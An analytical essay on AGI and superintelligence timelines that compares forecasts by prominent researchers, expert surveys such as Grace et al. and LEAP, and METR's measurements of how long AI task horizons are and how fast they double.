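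澎湃新闻 reports that one reason for the October revision is progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis also runs. Isomorphic claims that its newest system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, the previous leading model, on the hardest cases of predicting how drugs bind to proteins. This is a good reason to expect faster progress in biology, but it is weak evidence for a coming system with every human cognitive ability, because a program that fits molecules to proteins can't do unrelated cognitive work.

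Legg's change is bigger than it looks. The Decoder had reported his 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 about a year earlier. In November 2026, Digg reported a provisional 65% in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By then, about half of the time had passed. If the original 50% was spread evenly over the two years, someone who learned only that minimal AGI had not yet arrived would have lowered their forecast to about 33% for the remaining year, roughly half of Legg's 65%.

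Altman told TIME that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short path to superintelligence, but "now I think it may happen". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes the remark with scorn and adds that Altman had said thirteen months earlier that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. If Altman believed that, he should have been less surprised by 2026 than he says he was.

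Amodei has been making similar forecasts for longer. In a 2023 interview, quoted in a forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, he said that a model able to pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. At Davos in January 2025, he gave the same two to three years for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, a far harder test. Those three years end in January 2028, so the second forecast can soon be checked.

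Patel, a writer and interviewer rather than a researcher, had argued for a year and a half, as a sceptic would, that models are held back by their inability to learn on the job. He still thinks so, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

Many of the November revisions followed METR's report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they went in the right direction, but *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that people should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace all along. He also worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. If he's right about the delay, the cluster of revisions in one month is a sign of when people paid attention rather than of a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

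### What the sceptics doubt

LeCun has left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on world models. These systems learn to predict what will happen next in their surroundings, including the effects of their own actions. He thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Seoul in October, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already built up. He expects progress to come gradually, field by field, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

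LeCun's conclusion hasn't changed since early 2025, when he told the news agency AFP that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. But “outside mathematics and software” is a large exception, because people with short timelines take most of their evidence from those two areas. His objection is also to one method, and human-level AI could still arrive fairly soon by another if his own company succeeds.

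In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving. According to Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026), LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Specialised cars do drive themselves in several cities, so his objection holds only if superintelligence means a single general system. That is a fair reading of the word, but Wang was describing something narrower, AI that surpasses top humans in science, problem-solving and technology, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

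Marcus called Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, produced with Claude's help, “truly, genuinely amazing” but denied that it has much to do with AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that real AGI wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. Alpöge gave Claude more credit for the final stage, writing that “Claude far outpaced me near the finish line” (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus's argument is a good one against superintelligence, but it fails against minimal AGI, because hardly any human could have proved the hypothesis alone either, and nobody concludes from this that ordinary people lack general intelligence.

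Marcus's other evidence is more relevant to the lower thresholds. Models still make things up, he says, and by September 2026 AI had solved few if any of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024, some of which ordinary people could do. When Elon Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, Marcus offered to bet him $1 million against it, but Musk didn't respond.

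Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents worth hiring were about ten years away. Agents at the time couldn't keep learning on the job and were poor at operating a computer, and he expected each problem to take years of ordinary work to fix. His view is closer to Bengio's than it sounds, because both expect AI to become that capable and their timelines differ by a factor of two.

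Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), raised a more basic objection when he told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people write and so never find out what happens when they act. Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, doubts that researchers know what they are forecasting. In *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), she argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can keep gaining, and that only long scientific study will show what AGI could mean.

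Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), mainly forecast AI's economic effects rather than when it will reach human level. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because companies, courts and hospitals change slowly, whatever models can do in a laboratory. All five researchers made their statements before the results that changed Christiano's view. Because even a famous proof doesn't speed up institutions' adoption of AI, those results affect Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast least.

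### Disagreeing about the event and disagreeing about the facts

When asked in 2023 when AI would reach human level, Amodei began with "It depends on the thresholds." Legg's forecast is earlier than Hassabis's, but it uses a lower threshold. Legg gives a 65% chance that a system able to do what most people typically do will arrive before 2028. Hassabis puts the arrival of a system with every ability of the human mind no earlier than late 2028.

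Hassabis's AGI is closest to what Legg calls full AGI, which Legg expected three to six years after minimal AGI. Counting from the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis therefore expects roughly the same threshold to be reached one to five years sooner than Legg does. However, Legg gave the three-to-six-year gap about a year before his latest estimate and may have shortened it since, in which case the two may hardly disagree.

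Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the facts, since they gave different probabilities for the same event by the same deadline. In a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, an author at the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to take over AI research soon, put it above 50%. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at around 20%.

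Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that their disagreement is about how far AI could speed up its own development if AI companies had a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI would use those resources more efficiently to do research, which would produce still better AI. Kokotajlo expects this loop to continue for a long way once AI has fully automated AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that the loop would pack, say, ten years of progress into six months. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

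Whether the explosion happens before 2029 won't be strong evidence about which of them is the better forecaster. Kokotajlo gave it at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did, and Erdil gave it not happening at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. Smaller predictions that anyone can check may help sooner. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

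### Inside knowledge and financial interest

Seven of the fifteen rows belong to people who work for an AI developer or sit on its board, if LeCun's start-up counts. Researchers at the big developers have an advantage because they see models months before anyone else and know which experiments failed. Benjamin Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and found that company leaders had expected slightly too much progress, while AI experts and superforecasters had expected too little. That fits the idea that inside knowledge helps people forecast, at least about the next year or so.

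Company insiders' advantage in forecasting AI shrinks the further ahead they look. An unreleased model is good evidence about what the public will be able to use in six months, but much weaker evidence about whether some obstacle, which insiders haven't seen either, will appear in 2029. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus discusses Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus says Coxon can testify to what people in those companies believe, but that some of his claims fall outside his expertise. Similarly, an insider's report that all his colleagues expect AGI by 2028 is good evidence that they expect it, but much weaker evidence that it will arrive by then.

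Critics often say that company forecasts are advertising. In Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting says that businesses have “made these big investments, and they have to pay off”. He thinks that even the companies' warnings help sell the product, because if a machine is so dangerous that only its maker can run it, everyone else depends on the maker. Marcus similarly argues that Musk's missed deadlines always err in the direction that raises his share price.

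The incentive is real, but it is a rather poor predictor of the forecasts. Erdil draws a salary from Google DeepMind and gives a much lower probability than Kokotajlo, who works for a small forecasting group. Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board, wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which is hard to explain as advertising. Sceptics have interests too, since LeCun's new company is worth more if language models are a dead end. Even he, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), calls talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

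Selection explains the optimism at AI companies better than lying does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies developing them. Even if everyone there is sincere, their agreement is weak evidence for outsiders, because most of those who disagreed never applied. Universities have the opposite bias, since people who doubt present techniques are more likely to work there.

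Selection can explain why insiders started out with short forecasts, but not why Altman, Hassabis and Legg shortened theirs in 2026, since all three had been in their jobs for years. Either they saw new evidence, their incentives changed, or they influenced one another.

Short forecasts also come from researchers who have nothing obvious to gain from hype. Bengio is a university professor who campaigns for limits on AI companies, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. If money were the main reason for short forecasts, their timelines should be at least as long as Karpathy's. But Bengio says about five years, and Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that five to 20 years was a reasonable bet for AGI, CNN reported, after previously expecting 30 to 50. Both men moved a long way from views they had held for most of their careers.

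Their dates are still later than those of Hassabis or Amodei. The gap may reflect hype, or it may exist because Hinton's figure is more than a year old and Bengio's latest dates from January 2026, before the results that led others to revise their forecasts. The test therefore rules out the charge that short forecasts are *only* marketing, but not the possibility that company heads shorten theirs by a few years.

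Researchers with no stake in AI companies may still rely on evidence that depends on those companies. Bengio took his five-year figure from a METR curve based on the companies' models, and in 2024 he attributed a similar range to “many leading researchers”, some of whom presumably work for them. He and Hinton also spent decades arguing that large neural networks would work when most of the field disagreed. Having been right may incline them to expect that the same approach will lead to human-level AI. LeCun made the same argument for decades but reached the opposite conclusion, so this history can't fully determine their views. The three shared the Turing Award for deep learning and still disagree about what it will lead to, so expertise in the field isn't enough to establish when human-level AI will arrive.

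*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes the complaint about shared assumptions more rudely, describing a subculture of people "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". Something like this does happen. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Christiano's interview added to his own reasons for expecting enormous changes within months. It is sensible to respond this way to someone who knows more, but a reader who counts Christiano and Häggström as two separate forecasts counts some of the same evidence twice.

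If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among the people in the table, but most of them have read the same METR report and seen the same proofs, and many of them talk to one another. Short timelines from many well-known researchers may therefore be little stronger evidence than those from the best-informed two or three.

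## What surveys of many experts find

Putting the same written question to hundreds or thousands of researchers is one way to avoid relying on a few famous people who talk to each other. The British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed a smaller group, 67 computer scientists, in 1972. Only 1% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within ten years, and 25% expected it to take more than 50. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said machines never would.

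Both polls appear in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), along with a larger one that the two philosophers ran themselves. The biggest surveys since then come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Two newer surveys are from 2026. One is the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The other, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compares Anthropic's staff with the American public.

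| Survey | Date | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people invited | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2060 |
| | | | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
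| | | | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP Wave 8 | April–May 2026 | A standing panel of experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | 1,334 Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% say yes |
| | | 10,980 US adults | The same | 39% say yes |

The first and second rows define "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) differently, so the 20-year gap between them doesn't mean experts became that much more pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that can carry out *most* professions as well as a *typical* person. HLMI in the later surveys is much harder to achieve because it covers every task. Of the definitions in these surveys, Müller and Bostrom's is the closest to Bengio's October sentence, but the answers they collected are now about 14 years old.

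### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups, and enthusiasm for the subject probably affected who replied. Responses came from 65% of the people at two AGI conferences, 29% of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and 10% of a Greek professional association. The median was 2040 for the AGI conference attendees, 2048 for the fourth group, from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both the most-cited authors and the Greek researchers. The overall median was also 2040 because the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 answers.

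Some people refused on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, who wrote that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire". If many of those who didn't respond agreed with him, the published median is too early. Müller and Bostrom personally pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer, but only three gave one, which is far too few to tell.

The possible error from nonresponse is large. About 85 people, half of those who replied, put the 50% date at 2040 or earlier. The share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from 15% to 85%, depending on how the 379 who did not reply would have answered.

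Grace and colleagues had a much better sample. In 2023 they surveyed people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and they found that most groups of researchers took part at similar rates. This is some evidence that the sample wasn't skewed toward particular groups, but researchers who find the whole question silly could still be missing from every group.

### How Grace and colleagues get one date from thousands of answers

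The 2047 in the table is the year when the average of the participants' forecast curves reaches 50%, not the median researcher's answer. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, which allows for a long tail of late dates), then averaged the curves.

The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the typical researcher in 2023 saw a one-in-ten chance of HLMI within four years. The average would also have been 10% if 15% of researchers had thought HLMI two-thirds likely by 2027 and everyone else had ruled it out. Either way, the figure shows that short timelines already had real support among ordinary AI researchers in 2023.

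The forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level AI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the next survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The larger sample doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the four newly added venues gave answers similar to everyone else's.

Their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. Compared with 2016, researchers had pushed back the expected dates for 15 of 18 tasks. So the large shift in the headline date probably came more from a changed impression of where the field was going than from a recalculation based on individual tasks. That impression may have been right, since people can notice that a method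 is more general than they had thought without knowing how it will affect particular tasks.

The 2023 survey seems to be the latest round. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still called it the most recent large survey. The most-quoted expert date therefore predates the first reasoning models.

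### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

In the same 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered the question about every task and 774 answered the one about every occupation. The dates at which the two forecasts reach 50% are 69 years apart, compared with 104 years in the 2022 survey and 75 in the 2016 survey. It is hard to see what could justify such large gaps between two events that are nearly the same.

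Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about all occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will naturally give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. If that is the main reason, the HLMI date may be too early, because respondents had thought less about the hard cases.

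80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers charity, offers another possibility, which is that respondents imagine people keeping some jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines are better at every task. The question told them to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself and to consider feasibility rather than adoption, but they may have missed these instructions. Sarma and colleagues' review confuses feasibility with adoption when it describes full automation as requiring “economic deployment”. Language models wrote most of its first draft and researchers checked it, so this mistake is evidently easy for both to make.

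A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half the participants for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely it would be within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in about 2057. Participants were assigned to the two versions at random, so the wording must have caused nearly all of the difference.

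Rewording one question can double the predicted wait, so the 2047 estimate is not precise to within a few years. Changes between survey rounds are more reliable because both rounds used the same mixture of wordings. Even the wording that produced the longer wait in 2023 gave 34 years, less than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

### How to read LEAP's 2050

Unlike the older surveys, LEAP questions the same panel every month, so the institute can track how the members' views change and later score their forecasts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Its "AI experts" are a broader group than in the older surveys, and more than half are economists or policy researchers. They may know less about training a model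 than the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, but more about what accountants and air-traffic controllers do, which is relevant because LEAP's definition of AGI covers every desk job.

The 2050 from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, is the middle of a wide range. If AGI arrives before 2100 at all, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the panel's 80% for that "if" gives the overall chances:

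| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance overall, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance on these figures passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s, well after the "2050" people quote. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median was 2047 instead of 2050.

Multiplying a panel's median probabilities gives only an approximate overall median, which can be well off. For example, one expert might give AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. A second might give 80% and 30%, and a third 50% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances for AGI by 2050 are about 86%, 24% and 25%, so the median is 25%.

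The error disappears if ranking the experts by how likely they think AGI is gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it, because the same expert is then the median in both rankings. Opinions about AI tend to follow this pattern, so the figures in the table are probably close, though confirming that would require the individual answers.

In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a programmer eight hours, with 80% reliability, in 2030. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028. The panel still put AGI some 20 years later, which suggests that the date is late because they thought AGI would require much more than this ability.

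Most of the delay must therefore come from the rest of the definition, which requires AI to do every other occupation at the level of a very good professional and at a limited cost. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly notes that individuals who expect benchmark scores to rise quickly can still have long timelines if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who has short timelines, and Ege Erdil, who doesn't.

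### Asking forecasters to predict the panel

The institute misreported the answers to a question in LEAP's first wave. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" at that date. The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave that the world would best match the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that these can be very different numbers.

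Suppose you think rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance that the panel's verdict is "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The actual question was even harder because it asked for a share of people rather than a probability. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and titotal reasonably concludes that nobody can now tell which question the others thought they were answering.

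The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording of its report, which now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panellists, as do the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the design on the grounds that a count of panellists can be scored, while a question about the world can't, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the report had five main findings, each based on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the rest of the report is still valid but suggested asking people directly what they believe as well as asking a question that can be scored. That seems right, and it would require one extra answer from each panellist.

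The AGI question in Wave 8 is also about what the panel will agree on, but this distorts the answers less because forecasters give the probability of a majority and the dates are far off. A forecaster who puts AGI by 2050 at 40% might think the panel has a 90% chance of recognising AGI if it has arrived and a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it if it hasn't. That forecaster should answer 39%. The same doubts matter more for early dates, where someone who believes the probability is 5% should answer about 9%. The defence of this wording is also weaker for the AGI question, because LEAP is a three-year project and nobody will be able to score a 2050 forecast by polling the panel unless somebody reassembles it.

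Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem in the 2030 question, also objected to its scenarios in a comment on titotal's post. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. The median forecast on the site Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, though under stricter conditions. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no suitable option, and might have assumed the middle one was the sensible default. This is a good objection to the scenario question, but it doesn't apply to the AGI question, which doesn't ask respondents to choose among scenarios.

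### Anthropic's staff and the public

Sacher and colleagues asked when AI would match a skilled expert at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but they disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030, and not only about Nobel-level discoveries. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

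The 91% and 39% are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly with LEAP's probabilities. Someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 99% sure both count as a yes. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the analysis leaves them out. Counting them as people who don't expect the discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When the polling firm repeated the survey in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

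A Nobel-level discovery is also a poor proxy for AGI, because a system could make one in chemistry and still be very bad at running a school. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November arguably comes close to such a discovery already, though mathematics has no Nobel Prize. The question about people's own work is more relevant to Bengio's claim, but each person answered it for one job, and jobs at an AI company are unusual. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. The staff may be extrapolating from what they see every day in a workplace full of programmers.

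### Superintelligence in the surveys

Survey researchers have usually asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In 2012–13 the median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years. The most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions would be after high-level machine intelligence, and in 2023 the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30.

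These answers have hardly changed in a decade, even though the forecast date for HLMI has moved a lot. The typical surveyed researcher expects many years between HLMI and superintelligence, whereas Christiano and Kokotajlo take seriously a gap of a year or less. Citing 2047 as the experts' date for superintelligence therefore leaves out the step from HLMI to superintelligence, which the same experts thought would probably be slow.

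### Why the survey dates are later than the famous ones

Part of the gap exists because Bengio and Legg set much lower bars than LEAP's AGI or HLMI. Many short-timeline forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. LEAP's definition has no such assumption, so LEAP's forecast of 2050 has to allow for wars, bans and collapses of investment.

That can't explain everything, because Hassabis's AGI is at least as demanding as LEAP's and he puts it in 2028 or 2029, so the forecasters themselves must also disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of what company leaders were saying about superintelligence. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. In a group that divided, somebody will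 always hold an extreme view, and journalists are more likely to contact that person than someone with a view near the middle.

Experts who make bold forecasts are more likely to become famous, but the middle answer in a survey isn't automatically the best estimate either. As 80,000 Hours points out, publishing papers on one kind of algorithm doesn't make someone good at judging a whole field. In Todd's scoring, company leaders did better than experts and superforecasters, which is a reason to move the survey dates somewhat earlier. The scoring is a weak guide to how much earlier, because most of the forecasts that have come due concern benchmarks, and the LEAP panel expects a long wait mainly because of factors other than benchmark performance.

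The panel's views can also be slow to change. By Wave 8, the institute had repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Over nine months of rapid progress, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

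The Wave 8 answers all predate GPT-6 Astra, the run of mathematical proofs in October and November, and METR's report on the pace at Anthropic. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and Alpöge and Claude did it in 2026. The institute doesn't seem to have asked its AGI question again since May. When it does, the new date will show whether the evidence that changed Christiano's and Legg's forecasts also changes those of a few hundred less well-known people, most of whom don't work for an AI company.

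## Whether the tasks AI can finish will keep getting longer

Bengio expects the tasks AI can finish to keep getting longer at about the recent rate, and his argument depends first on this. Nearly all the evidence for the trend comes from METR, which published its curve in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person, so that the same scale works for a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025. Ordinary benchmarks can't do this, because models go from failing nearly all of a benchmark to passing nearly all of it within a few years, and a score of 70% on one benchmark can't be compared with 70% on another.

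A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand workers could each do one.

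### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

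METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and times them, giving them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the remaining times for each task, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

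Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each, and each run counts as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit estimates h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from eight hours to 16. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), because an 80% chance means odds of four to one.

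The two horizons can be far apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is about 0.84, which makes the curve shallow. The model would then have a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task, 76% for a four-hour task and 24% for a 64-hour task. It would be at least 90% reliable only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

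The gap may arise because longer tasks offer more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether agents fail at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay. If they did, the chance of success would be 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then always be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 5.2 hours for Mythos Preview. Its actual 80% horizon is shorter, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in earlier models too.

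Differences between tasks of the same length probably explain much of the rest. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, found that when an AI repeated a task, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

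So a 50% horizon mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and only partly chance variation between attempts. Running the model again after it fails often won't help, but a manager who learns which tasks it fails at can give those to somebody else.

### Why the doubling time keeps falling

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

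| Published | Tasks behind the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks, 14 of them eight hours or longer | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer | 4.3 months |
| November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | 3.6 months |

The seven-month and 4.3-month doubling times in the table measure different things, so they don't show that progress nearly doubled in speed between March 2025 and November 2026. The seven months is an average over models since 2019, while the 4.3 months covers only models since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the causes. With the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019 and 165 days for models since 2023. With the new tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. About half of the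 apparent speed-up therefore came from leaving out the early years, and about half from changing the tasks.

The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better but admits that it probably draws on a slightly different range of difficulty. Measured over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time on the new suite is still 196 days, so the seven-month figure is a longer average that has not been refuted.

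There is still good evidence that the pace picked up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. METR's own figure for models since 2024 is 89 days, though that rests on few models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, though one of them was METR's time horizon itself. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

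*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links the faster pace to reinforcement learning. It estimates that horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure. But it expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for something can quickly increase that share tenfold, which is impossible once the share reaches half.

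That mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that the fastest rate will last until 2030. So far the slowdown hasn't appeared. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November update. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities “are getting harder to measure”.

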